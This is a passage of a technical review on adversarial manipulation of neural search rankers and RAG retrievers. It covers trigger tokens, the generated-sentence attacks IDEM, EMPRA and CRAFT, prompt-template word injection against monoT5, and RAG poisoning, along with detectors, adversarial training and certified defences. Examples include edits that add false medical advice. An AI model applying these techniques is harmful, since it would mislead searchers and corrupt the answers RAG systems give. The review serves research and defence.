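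Tokens had a much larger effect at the start of the document than in the middle, at the end, or next to the words with the largest derivatives. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT rankers have learned to treat words at the beginning as more relevant, but they did not test this. If they are right, words in the opening of a page count for more, a little like words in the title did in the search engines of the 1990s. BM25 gives no extra weight to early words when it scores a page as a single block of text.

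About half of the tokens that raised documents were words from the search query. Among the rest, "tornadoes" and "hurricane" helped documents in many unrelated searches, and the set of five tokens that worked best across all the ClueWeb09 queries included "earthquakes", "childbirth" and "Wikipedia". "Acceptable" was the most reliable word for pushing documents down. When Wang and colleagues added the five most frequent harmful tokens to every top-ranked page, the pages fell by 83 places on average.

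The recurring words in the ranking experiments resemble the "good words" used against spam filters, since an attacker could reuse them without studying each search. They are harder to explain than triggers such as "nobody", which reflected word counts in the training data, because they were not common in the collection and had no strong statistical link with relevance. Many concerned nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine, which could reflect BERT's original training or the topics of the search queries. Wang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

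### From odd tokens to fluent sentences

Strings of unrelated tokens are easy to filter out. One common test is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · the sum over all N words of log P(word | the words before it))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Nonsense has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

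Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, tried to pass this test by adding a whole sentence. Their method, IDEM, uses BART, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. The attacker writes out the search query, then "It is known that" followed by a gap, and then the target document. BART fills the gap with a sentence that connects the two. The attacker collects up to 500 such sentences of at most 12 words, tries each one at every position between the document's sentences, and picks the version with the highest combined score:

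combined score = α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance

A BERT model scores coherence by estimating whether one piece of text plausibly follows another, and a surrogate ranker scores relevance. The surrogate only chooses among finished sentences, so it does not have to imitate the target closely. Chen and colleagues set α, the weight on coherence, to 0.5 for documents that started in the top 100 and to 0.1 for documents at the bottom, where the attack most needs to increase relevance.

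EMPRA, which Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, introduced a year later, starts from the document's own sentences. It converts a sentence into a list of numbers and moves it towards an "anchor", such as the search query or the page that currently ranks first:

new numbers = old numbers + η · clip(gradient of the similarity to the anchor, −ε, ε)

The clip limits each step so that the sentence keeps some of its original meaning. After 25 steps, a second model turns the numbers back into a sentence. EMPRA then chooses a sentence and a position the same way IDEM does.

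Bigdeli and colleagues illustrate the methods with a page about nutrition in pregnancy that ranked 91st in a search for "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" PAT, one of the methods they compared, adds a few tokens to the start of the text, as Wang and colleagues' method does, but also penalises text that does not read fluently.

| Method | Change to the page | New rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
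| No attack | – | 91 | 19.2 |
| PRADA | "minerals" became "metallurgical", "taking" became "took" | 49 | 100.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Added "aanatnat anyone canva taking 167 x" and two more tokens | 1 | 95.2 |
| PAT | Added "no, if anyone could even take preca" | 1 | 33.8 |
| IDEM | Added "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." | 2 | 18.4 |
| EMPRA | Added a sentence beginning "During pregnancy, anyone can take a prenatal vitamin" | 1 | 17.6 |

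The last two pages read smoothly, but both now give medical advice that the original did not. The coherence score only measures whether the new sentence fits its surroundings, so it doesn't keep the page accurate.

The full test used 1,000 MS MARCO search queries. BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages for each query, and the neural reranker MiniLM ordered them. Bigdeli and colleagues attacked five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five ranked last, then counted how many reached the top ten. They ran each attack with two helper models, a surrogate trained on MiniLM's results for 6,837 queries and a general-purpose ranker trained on public questions and answers. The general-purpose ranker requires no contact with MiniLM.

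| Method | From 51–100 to top ten: surrogate | From 51–100 to top ten: general ranker | From the bottom five to top ten: surrogate | From the bottom five to top ten: general ranker | Perplexity (originals 37.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4 |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 50.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.4% | 61.5% | 17.7% | 107.9 |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% | 29.1% | 36.4 |
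| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 64.9% | 35.1% | 34.4 |

(Perplexity is for passages from ranks 51 to 100, attacked with the surrogate.)

PRADA does badly by this stricter measure, even though 77.9% of its passages from ranks 51 to 100 rose by at least one place. Methods that write the new text with the helper model lose far more effectiveness than IDEM and EMPRA when the attacker has only a general ranker.

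The comparison also included a cruder attack that needs no surrogate and simply copies the search query to the start of the passage. It brought 86.9% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 and 47.8% of those from the bottom into the top ten. EMPRA did better only with the surrogate trained on thousands of result lists. With a surrogate trained on 200 queries, or with any of the four general rankers that Bigdeli and colleagues tried, it did worse than copying, by margins that ranged from slight to large. For an attacker with little access to the target, these methods are therefore useful mainly for disguising the attack, rather than for reaching a higher rank.

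It remains uncertain how well these edits escape notice. EMPRA's passages had lower perplexity than the originals, but the human test was too small and too noisy to confirm that they looked natural. Two people rated 32 documents for each method. They marked half of the unedited originals as manipulated, and their fluency ratings agreed barely more often than chance.

### Training a language model on a ranker's feedback

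Large language models can write fluent sentences without these methods. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite each passage to rank higher, 65.0% of the passages from ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten. AttChain, published in 2025, has a language model rewrite the document in five steps and tests each version on the target ranker. In the same year, members of the EMPRA team tried in-context learning, in which the prompt shows the model how to do the task.

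*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026) argues that prompting a language model gives uneven results because the model has never learned which sentences succeed with a ranker. The paper's method, CRAFT, trains the model to learn which ones do.

First, a language model reads the search query, the target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences to add. Each sentence must use at least five key terms (or close equivalents) from the query and the top passages, but not answer the query. The researchers insert the sentences at different positions, check how MiniLM ranks the result, and ask the language model to improve on the best attempts, for up to five rounds. They keep the sentences that lifted a passage from ranks 51–100 into the top ten, or from the bottom five into the top 50. They collected 5,580 such successes from 1,000 queries.

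A second language model then learns to imitate these sentences. Last comes a step called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of sentences written for the same passage. One of the pair, s⁺, reached the top ten, and the other, s⁻, came as close as possible without getting there. The model trains on this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a sentence, β is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates the successful sentence from the near miss, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the successful sentence becomes more probable than the near miss. With this step, 44.5% of passages from ranks 51–100 reached the top ten in the main test, up from 25.6%.

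The table compares CRAFT with three earlier methods on two sets of search queries. Both use MS MARCO passages and MiniLM, and the percentages are again the share of passages that reached the top ten.

| Method | From 51–100: MS MARCO queries | From 51–100: TREC 2019 queries | From the bottom five: MS MARCO queries | From the bottom five: TREC 2019 queries | Perplexity (originals 45.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
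| IDEM | 32.1% | 63.9% | 8.3% | 26.2% | 43.7 |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 44.2% | 40.0 |
| AttChain | 34.5% | 64.8% | 12.2% | 35.0% | 46.5 |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 79.5% | 22.2% | 56.9% | 42.5 |

(Perplexity is for the MS MARCO queries.)

CRAFT barely beats EMPRA on passages that start in the top 100. Its advantage is larger on passages from the bottom of the list, where its rate is double EMPRA's on the MS MARCO queries.

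These numbers are not comparable with those from the EMPRA study, even though both used MS MARCO queries and the same target. The CRAFT test's MS MARCO set is unusually difficult because the first stage had failed to produce a good enough sentence for 125 of its 200 queries. EMPRA's rate was 43.5% in the CRAFT test, against 74.3% or 95.6% in its original test, which shows how much the choice of queries and set-up can matter.

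In one successful case, CRAFT moved a page about tax forms for employees of a religious congregation from 72nd to fourth in a search for "learn how to fill out income tax return". It did this by adding a sentence at the top saying that filling out income tax returns involves checking each section carefully. The sentence doesn't help the searcher but contains most of the words in the search, so it is keyword stuffing in grammatical form. Putting the keywords at the top is also a familiar tactic. In the examples that the researchers generated for passages ranked 51 to 100, the very beginning was the best place for the new sentence in 3,134 of 5,000 cases.

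The failures are a sign that MiniLM does more than match words. For a search about the length of a day on Venus, CRAFT added a sentence about Venus to a page on waiting times for disability hearings, and the page still ranked too low to count as a success. In another failure, it added a sentence about the straddle, a financial strategy, to a page about gymnastics. Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model classify the causes of 100 failures from the bottom of the list, and it attributed 67 to this kind of mismatch between sentence and page. Among failures from ranks 51 to 100, the most common cause was that the sentence repeated information already in the passage.

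Bigdeli and colleagues say that CRAFT needs no access to the target after training, but their published procedure still uses a ranker to find the top passages and to choose the best of several sentences and positions. Tests on rankers not used to choose the sentences therefore give the fairest estimate for an attacker without access. On the TREC 2019 queries, CRAFT brought 76.2% and 72.3% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten of two other BERT-style rerankers. The share fell to 53.7% for a newer ranker that compares vectors, as neural retrievers do, and to 41.1% for RankZephyr, a reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Part of the drop may be because the researchers chose the passages by their rank under MiniLM, and some started lower under the other rankers.

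### Promotion with a single word

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern parallel to exploiting one keyword's weight, an attack that changes one word per document. To choose the word, the attacker converts each word of the search query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and finds the vocabulary word whose list is closest to the average. Karmakar and colleagues call this word the query centre, which might be "camera" for the query "cheap digital cameras".

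They tried three ways of placing the word. The simplest puts it at the start of the document, and another uses it to replace the most similar word already there. Neither requires access to the ranker. The third, a white-box method, uses derivatives to find the 20 most influential positions, tries the word at each, and keeps the version with the highest score.

The attacks targeted two rerankers, one built on BERT and the other, monoT5, on a different language model. The results below are for 43 TREC 2019 search queries, with 100 passages each. Karmakar and colleagues also ran PRADA with full access to the rankers, because training a surrogate would have taken too much computing power.

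| Method | BERT: documents that rose | BERT: average gain in places | monoT5: documents that rose | monoT5: average gain in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| Word replaces the most similar one | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% | 7.5 |
| Word at the best of 20 positions | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% | 11.8 |
| PRADA (changes about 10–12% of the text) | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% | 11.6 |

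One well-placed word thus achieved most of PRADA's success rate on BERT and about the same rate as PRADA on monoT5. The single-word methods did somewhat worse on the TREC 2020 queries, where the best one succeeded 87.1% of the time on BERT and 59.5% on monoT5.

The position of an added search word greatly affects a document's score in the BERT ranker but makes no difference in BM25. The opening is the most sensitive place overall, and so the best single position to use for every document, but trying 20 positions on each document finds a better one for many of them.

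The gains are small. A rise of 13 places takes a page from 60th to 47th, where few people would see it. Karmakar and colleagues argue that this can still matter in systems that pass only part of the list to another ranking stage. Documents between about 40th and 80th place were the easiest to raise, perhaps because those near the top already score as high as they can and those near the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. The study did not compare the query centre with a random word, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on choosing the query centre.

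### How close the tests come to real search

In all of these experiments, the document was already among 100 or 1,000 candidates when the attack began. On the web, a retriever would first have to select it, and the edit can affect whether that happens. Adding a sentence full of search words should raise the document's BM25 score. PRADA could lower it, because replacing a search word with a synonym removes an exact match. If the retriever then misses the document, the edit can't improve its final rank, even if the reranker would have placed it higher.

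CRAFT also makes passages about a third longer, adding about 20 tokens to an average of 58 words. The same sentence might have less effect on the ranking of a full web page, although a ranker that processes only the first few hundred words would still process an insertion at the start.

Most of the attacks assume the attacker knows the exact search query, and these studies provide little evidence on whether a sentence written for one wording of a question works for other wordings. Wang and colleagues optimised sets of tokens over all their search queries. These sets work across searches, but they read as nonsense and required white-box access. Bigdeli and colleagues leave attacks on groups of related queries to future work and expect them to be much harder.

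PRADA also depends on quick feedback. It may have to check a document's rank 50 times, once per replacement. Each check takes a moment in the laboratory, but on the web the attacker has to wait for the search engine to revisit the page. Pringle and colleagues found with their test pages that this could take months in the 1990s. Search engines are faster now, but the ranker and the competing pages can change between checks, whereas both stayed fixed in these tests. Surrogates reduce the number of checks, but they need training data that is hard to get from a public search engine. PRADA's surrogate learned from lists of 100 results for each of thousands of queries.

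The rankers in these tests scored pages by their text alone. In a real search engine, a spam filter may remove a page before its score matters, and links or users' clicks could keep an edited page below better-known competitors even when its text scores higher. Nobody has measured how much of the gain would remain in a real search engine. In 2022, Wu and colleagues named an attack on one as a next step, but the later studies also attacked publicly available models in the laboratory.

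## Detection, adversarial training and certificates for neural models, 2019 to 2026

A search engine can try to remove edited pages before they reach the ranker, train the ranker to ignore the edits, or calculate scores in a way that provably limits an edit's effect. Researchers have tested these defences mostly in the laboratory, against attacks such as HotFlip, PRADA and IDEM.

### Perplexity filters

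The simplest detector removes every document whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It works well on text produced by HotFlip and similar gradient searches, which ignore whether a token fits the words beside it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a retriever has found. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) reported an average perplexity of 290.6 for documents optimised to stop the model from answering, compared with 15.9 for ordinary documents.

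A few odd words are harder to spot in a long text. Suppose a 100-word passage has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds ten tokens that the language model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity rises to 35. On a 1,000-word page, the same ten tokens raise it only to 21. RAGuard, a filter introduced in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), therefore splits each text into two chunks and checks both the difference between their perplexities and the higher of the two. If all ten tokens come at the start of the 100-word passage, the first half has a perplexity of 62 and the second half 20.

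Perplexity filters do poorly against fluent attack text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested one on fluent documents planted to degrade a RAG system's answers. In a general question-answering collection, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 12.2 and hardly varied. Ordinary documents averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1. Many of them had higher perplexity than the planted ones, so the filter's AUC was only 0.548, little better than guessing. Among financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones, but a filter that removed unusually fluent text would also have removed some of the most reliable real passages.

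*Adversarial Decoding* (2024) used GPT-4o instead of perplexity to detect adversarial text, having it score each text's readability from 0 to 5. This caught the output of BEAST, an earlier attack that produces low-perplexity text, but not the documents generated by the paper's own method.

Perplexity filters that only reject text above an upper limit also miss keyword stuffing, because repetition lowers perplexity. Once "cheap cameras" has appeared several times on a page, a language model predicts "cameras" after "cheap" with near certainty, so every further copy lowers the page's perplexity. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that an attacker could duplicate planted text within a document until it looked more fluent than clean text. Ntoulas and colleagues had used the same predictability to catch stuffed pages, by looking for pages that compressed unusually well.

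### Trained detectors

Another option is to train a classifier on examples of edited documents. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, compared trained detectors with simpler filters on MS MARCO passages. They used PRADA, PAT and IDEM to produce about 144,000 edited passages for training and 10,000 for testing, and kept only those that the MiniLM reranker ranked higher after editing.

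The simpler filters included a keyword spam score based on TF-IDF and a filter that used a model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The trained detectors were fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. Half of the test documents were unedited originals, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

| Detector | PRADA (replaces words) | PAT (adds tokens) | IDEM (adds a sentence) |
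|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spam score | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% |
| Grammar | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on all three attacks | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on PRADA only | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on PAT only | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on IDEM only | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |

The trained detectors were almost perfect on the attacks they were trained on and close to chance on the others. The one trained on PRADA caught 0.4% of PAT's passages and none of IDEM's. The keyword spam score did best on IDEM, whose sentences are fluent but full of search words.

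High accuracy on a balanced test doesn't guarantee better search results. Chen and colleagues also filtered lists that each had up to 1,000 candidates, including at most three edited passages, and then ranked the remaining candidates with MiniLM. They measured MRR@10, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document (or zero if none is in the top ten), averaged over all searches.

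| Ranking | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 |
| Keyword spam score | 0.122 |
| Perplexity | 0.273 |
| Grammar | 0.304 |
| RoBERTa, given the document only | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa, given the document and the search query | 0.345 |

All three simpler filters did more damage than the attack. The perplexity filter caught about half of the edited passages, or one or two per search, but it also removed 26% of the originals, or about 260 per search. When Chen and colleagues tuned the filters' thresholds on realistic lists, the filters removed almost nothing at their best settings.

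Giving RoBERTa the search query raised its accuracy on the balanced test from 98.0% to 99.4% but made the rankings worse. Edited passages imitate relevant ones, so the detector learned to treat a close match with the query as a sign of an attack and discarded more of the relevant passages.

### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Many papers on filters for RAG systems report near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations and found that at least eight used planted documents that contained the target question word for word. In another five, the planted documents had a different giveaway, such as repetition or unusual length. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the filter wrongly removed clean documents at the threshold it would use in practice.

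Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the documents of PoisonedRAG, the attack used in many of these tests. The retriever still found 93% of the documents for their target questions, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They had to write their own version of RAGuard, so the original might do somewhat better or worse.

A detector with a fixed threshold can fail even when its scores still separate most edited documents from clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical documents to normal length with shuffled words and ran them through a detector they had trained. The AUC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the padded documents at its original threshold, up from none before padding. Most padded documents still scored higher than clean ones, but nearly all had dropped below the threshold. With a new threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean documents,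 the detector missed 32%. An attacker who knew how the detector worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

*GEO-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap between ordering texts by suspicion and deciding which to flag when a language model served as the detector. Of 15 ways to manipulate a ranking, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.70 on every one that clearly worked, and above 0.95 on several. At a fixed threshold, however, it flagged 60% of the texts that one attack produced with a Llama model but only 22% of those the same attack produced with a Qwen model. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tests another detector for this kind of manipulation under stricter rules. It fixes thresholds before testing, puts honest and manipulated texts through the same steps, and counts only successful attacks.

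Some detectors compare documents with each other. Attackers often plant several similar documents for one question, and *CleanBase* (2026) looks for such groups. An attacker who knows this can plant only one or two documents, which are too few to count as a group, or paraphrase them so that they are less alike. Both changes made the attacks less successful in most cases, even with no defence in place. This disadvantage may not last, because Kumar and Sahaym cite newer attacks that need only one document.

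### Training rankers on attacked documents

In adversarial training, the ranker's owner edits documents as an attacker would and adds the edited versions to the training data, much as Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on padded spam. The ranker learns that the edits do not make a document more relevant, but it may also learn to ignore words that are useful evidence in ordinary documents.

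Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, studied this trade-off. They divide a ranker's errors under attack into documents that it would misplace anyway and documents that it places correctly but that an edit could move. The second group can't be larger than the set of all documents that an edit could move, and finding out whether a document moves does not require knowing its correct position. Their method, PIAT, can therefore use documents that nobody has labelled for relevance. It minimises:

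loss = λ · L(clean) + (1 − λ) · L(attacked)

L(clean) is the usual penalty for scoring irrelevant documents above relevant ones. L(attacked) penalises any change in the order of the list after an attack, and λ sets the balance between the two. In one version of PIAT:

L(attacked) = −log P(original order | scores after the attack)

Suppose document A scores 2 and document B scores 1. The formula turns these scores into a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, that A comes first, which gives a loss of 0.31. If an edit raises B's score to 3, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training then changes the ranker so that the same edit raises B's score less.

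Liu and colleagues trained on attacked documents for 100,000 searches, replacing up to 20 words per document with synonyms, as PRADA does. They tested a BERT ranker on 1,000 other searches with nine attacked documents each.

| Training | MRR@10, clean lists | MRR@10, attacked lists | Attacked documents that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| With random synonym replacements | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
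| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training recovered a little over a third of the quality lost to the attack but lowered quality on clean lists by 0.009. PIAT improved both figures, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its use of unlabelled documents. There was still a trade-off between clean quality and protection. Raising λ too far made the ranker much easier to attack for a tiny gain on clean lists, while lowering it too far reduced clean quality with little gain in protection.

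PIAT was tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on, and more than a third of the attacked documents still rose by at least one place. Keyword stuffing is a harder test for a ranker trained only on other attacks. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) stuffed documents with search words, which moved them into the top ten 92.9% of the time against an ordinary BERT ranker and 57.1% of the time against one trained on PAT's edits.

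The study also tested training that alters the numbers representing each word inside the model rather than the words themselves. Keyword stuffing still succeeded 73.8% of the time, and another attack's success rate rose from 51.2% to 75.6%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 42 searches, so small differences mean little, but neither form of training came close to stopping keyword stuffing. The study did not include PIAT.

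Newer work suggests that adversarial training can have little effect on performance on clean text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measured retrievers on 12 collections with NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The average was 57.0 after standard training and 56.3 after the strongest training on HotFlip edits. Training on simpler edits raised it slightly, to between 57.2 and 57.4.

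*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) trains a reranker on pairs of documents to undo the advantage of pages rewritten to rank higher in AI search. In some pairs, the reranker must rank the original page above its rewritten version. In others, it must rank a different relevant page above the rewritten one, so that it doesn't just learn to compare two versions of the same text.

### Certificates for text classifiers

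Detectors and adversarial training can both fail against a new attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The first certificates for word replacement, in 2019, came from tracking the range of values that each layer of a neural network could produce when any word might be replaced by a synonym. This method did not work for BERT, which breaks words into pieces.

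Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs and so works with any model. It classifies many random variations of a text and takes a vote:

1. For each word, the method collects a pool of up to 100 related words.
2. It makes a random version of the text by drawing a replacement for each word from that word's pool, and classifies the result.
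3. It repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes.

An attacker can change the input text but can't control the random draws. The pools for synonyms such as "dull" and "boring" largely overlap, so replacing one with the other leaves most of the possible random versions unchanged.

Take a film review in which only "dull" and "slow" have synonyms that an attacker could use. Suppose the pool for "dull" shares at least 90% of its words with the pool of any of its synonyms, and the figure for "slow" is 80%. Then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the random versions are equally likely whatever the attacker does. The other 28% could all change their votes. In general, for R replaced words with overlaps q₁ to q_R:

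largest possible shift in a label's share of the vote = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

If the classifier labels 85% of the random versions "negative", it will still label at least 57% "negative" after the worst possible attack, so the review keeps its label and the method can certify it. At 75%, the worst case is 47%, so the method can't certify the review, even though there may be no attack that works. A third replaceable word with an overlap of 90% would raise the possible shift to 35.2 points, and even the review that started at 85% would narrowly miss certification, at 49.8%.

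A certified text is guaranteed to keep its label even if the attacker replaces every word, as long as each replacement comes from a fixed table of synonyms. Because the method estimates the vote from a sample, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it certifies a text wrongly.

An ordinary BERT classifier was 91% accurate on full-length film reviews, but TextFooler cut this to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues used smoothing to certify the correct label for 87.4% of reviews. The results depended heavily on the task. A smaller network reached 81.2% on film reviews but only 24.9% on Amazon reviews.

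Larger pools overlap more but also change the text more. For the smaller network on film reviews, pools of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on clean text and 65.6% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and pools of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

### Certificates for rankers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, adapted the idea to search. Their method, CertDR, averages a ranker's scores over random versions of each document. A search is certified for the top K if no document outside the top K can get in by replacing words with synonyms from a known table. This holds when:

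score of document K − score of document K+1 − largest possible shift > 0

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the largest possible shift is calculated from the overlaps as before. If the tenth document scores 0.80, the eleventh 0.65 and the largest shift is 0.10, the eleventh can reach at most 0.75, so the top ten is safe. A shift of 0.28, as in the film review, could lift the eleventh above the tenth. Few searches pass this test, because neighbouring documents often have similar scores and a document may contain many replaceable words.

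With a BERT ranker, CertDR certified the top ten for 3.0% of searches over full documents and 9.5% over passages. Its smoothing lowered MRR@10 on clean full documents from 0.443 to 0.364.

The certificate does not stop a document from rising in rank if it stays outside the top K. A page can move from 90th to 12th place, for example, without violating a certificate for the top ten. In certified searches over passages, PRADA still raised 57.4% of the documents it attacked, compared with 91.4% for a ranker without a defence. For full documents the figures were 40.0% and 96.7%, but the 40.0% comes from only six searches. Wu and colleagues also calculated the certificates on unattacked lists. If an edited page is already in the top ten, a certificate calculated afterwards does not protect against it.

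CertDR has to know which synonyms the attacker will use. RobustMask removes this requirement by hiding a random share of each document's words and averaging the scores over many such versions. An attacker's word can affect the score only in versions that show it, so any replacement word is allowed. If the attacker replaces R of a document's T words and each version shows k words, the average score can rise by at most:

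1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n, so the fraction is the share of versions in which all the replaced words are hidden. For a 58-word passage with three replaced words, the limit is 0.28 if each version shows six words (about 90% hidden) and 0.79 if it shows 23 (60% hidden).

The bound printed in *RobustMask* is much too small because it mistakenly multiplies by 1/C(T, k), the probability of each version, which the average already includes. If a two-word document shows one word at a time, and replacing one word raises the score from 0 to 1 whenever that word is visible, the average rises by 0.5, but the printed bound allows at most 0.25. For the 58-word passage with 23 visible words, C(T, k) is in the quadrillions, so the printed bound is practically zero. Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of searches, compared with 9.5%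 for CertDR, but their algorithm uses this bound, so the 58% figure is not proven.

Their measurements of actual attacks do not depend on the bound. The table shows how often two attacks on the BERT ranker moved a document into the top ten.

| Share of words hidden | Keyword stuffing | PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 11.9% | 23.8% |

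Randomly hiding words worked much better against keyword stuffing than adversarial training did, probably because most versions of a document then show only a few of the stuffed words. It barely changed ranking quality on clean MS MARCO passages, where MRR@10 was 0.343 with no words hidden, 0.340 with 30% hidden and 0.341 with 60% hidden. That comparison leaves out the 90% setting, which gave the best protection. The ranker also has to score 50 or more versions of each document instead of one.

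### Added words

Even with the correct formula, RobustMask's guarantee would not cover the keyword stuffing in this test. The researchers put the search words at the start of each document, cut the same amount of text from the end to keep the length constant, and treated the result as word replacement. But the guarantee compares the documents position by position. If an author adds "cheap" to the start of "waterproof cameras for diving trips" and drops the last word, the text becomes "cheap waterproof cameras for diving". Only one word is new, but all five positions now hold a different word, so a guarantee for up to four replaced words does not apply. CertDR's certificates don't apply to added words either, because an added word is not a synonym of anything in the original. Neither guarantee covers IDEM, EMPRA or CRAFT, which all add sentences.

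*Text-CRS* (2023) extended certificates for text classifiers to inserted, deleted and reordered words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced another approach, which *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted to text classifiers with more than two labels. It deletes each word at random with probability p and takes a vote on what remains. If an attacker adds r words, all of them disappear in a share pʳ of the random versions, and those versions are the same as if the attacker had done nothing. Therefore:

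a label's share of the vote after the attack ≥ pʳ · its share before the attack

Suppose a classifier with two labels takes a majority vote over many copies of a text, each with 90% of the words deleted at random, and 95% of the copies get the correct label. If an attacker adds six words, the correct label still has at least 0.9⁶ × 0.95, or 50.5%, of the vote. A seventh word lowers this minimum to 45.4%, so the correct label is no longer guaranteed to win.

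CRAFT's sentences are about 20 tokens long. To withstand 20 added words, the classifier would have to be right 95% of the time after deleting about 97% of the text, which would leave fewer than two words of an average MS MARCO passage. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate by text, so long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones.

These certificates are for classifiers. If a ranker averaged its scores in the same way with 90% of the words deleted, 20 added words could raise a document's score by up to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top ten would then be safe only if the tenth document scored at least 0.88 higher than the eleventh.

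## Inserting the search query into irrelevant text, 2024 to 2026

In the EMPRA experiments, copying the search query to the start of a passage moved most passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. Those passages were already candidates for the search, so many were probably close to its topic. Since 2024, researchers have also inserted search queries, and other words that a model associates with relevance, into text unrelated to the search. Their success rates range from zero to almost 100%, depending largely on the model and starting text, and partly on how each study defines success.

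### Words from the ranker's own prompt

MonoT5, a reranker built on the language model T5, receives each search query and document in the template "Query: [query] Document: [document] Relevant:". The document's score is the probability the model assigns to "true" as the next word. The template and the document form one text, so a page's author can put words from the template into the page.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested whether this raises a page's rank. In their example, someone searches for how long fleas live, and a page that sells flea remedies says only that fleas live a long time. MonoT5 scores the page 0.11, but repeating "true" at the start of the page raises the score to 0.46. The word is unrelated to fleas, so the page's author can try the same edit for every search, much as a spammer reuses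 a list of good words.

For the main test, BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages for each TREC 2019 and 2020 search query. Parry and colleagues added one to five copies of a word or phrase to the passages, at the start, at the end or at random points. The table shows the average number of ranks gained on the 2019 queries, apparently at the best setting for each phrase and model.

| Added text | monoT5-small | monoT5-base | monoT5-large | monoT5-3B |
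|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "relevant: true" | +5.4 | +31.1 | +4.7 | −5.1 |
| "relevant: false" | +4.2 | +47.4 | +9.0 | −3.1 |
| "information:" | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "important" | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

Adding five copies of "relevant:" to the start of passages raised them by 64 places on average in the base monoT5 model, and 78% of the passages rose. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was resistant to that word, but adding five copies of "important" at random positions raised passages by 42 places. An attacker who knows only that the target is a version of monoT5 would therefore have to guess which word to use.

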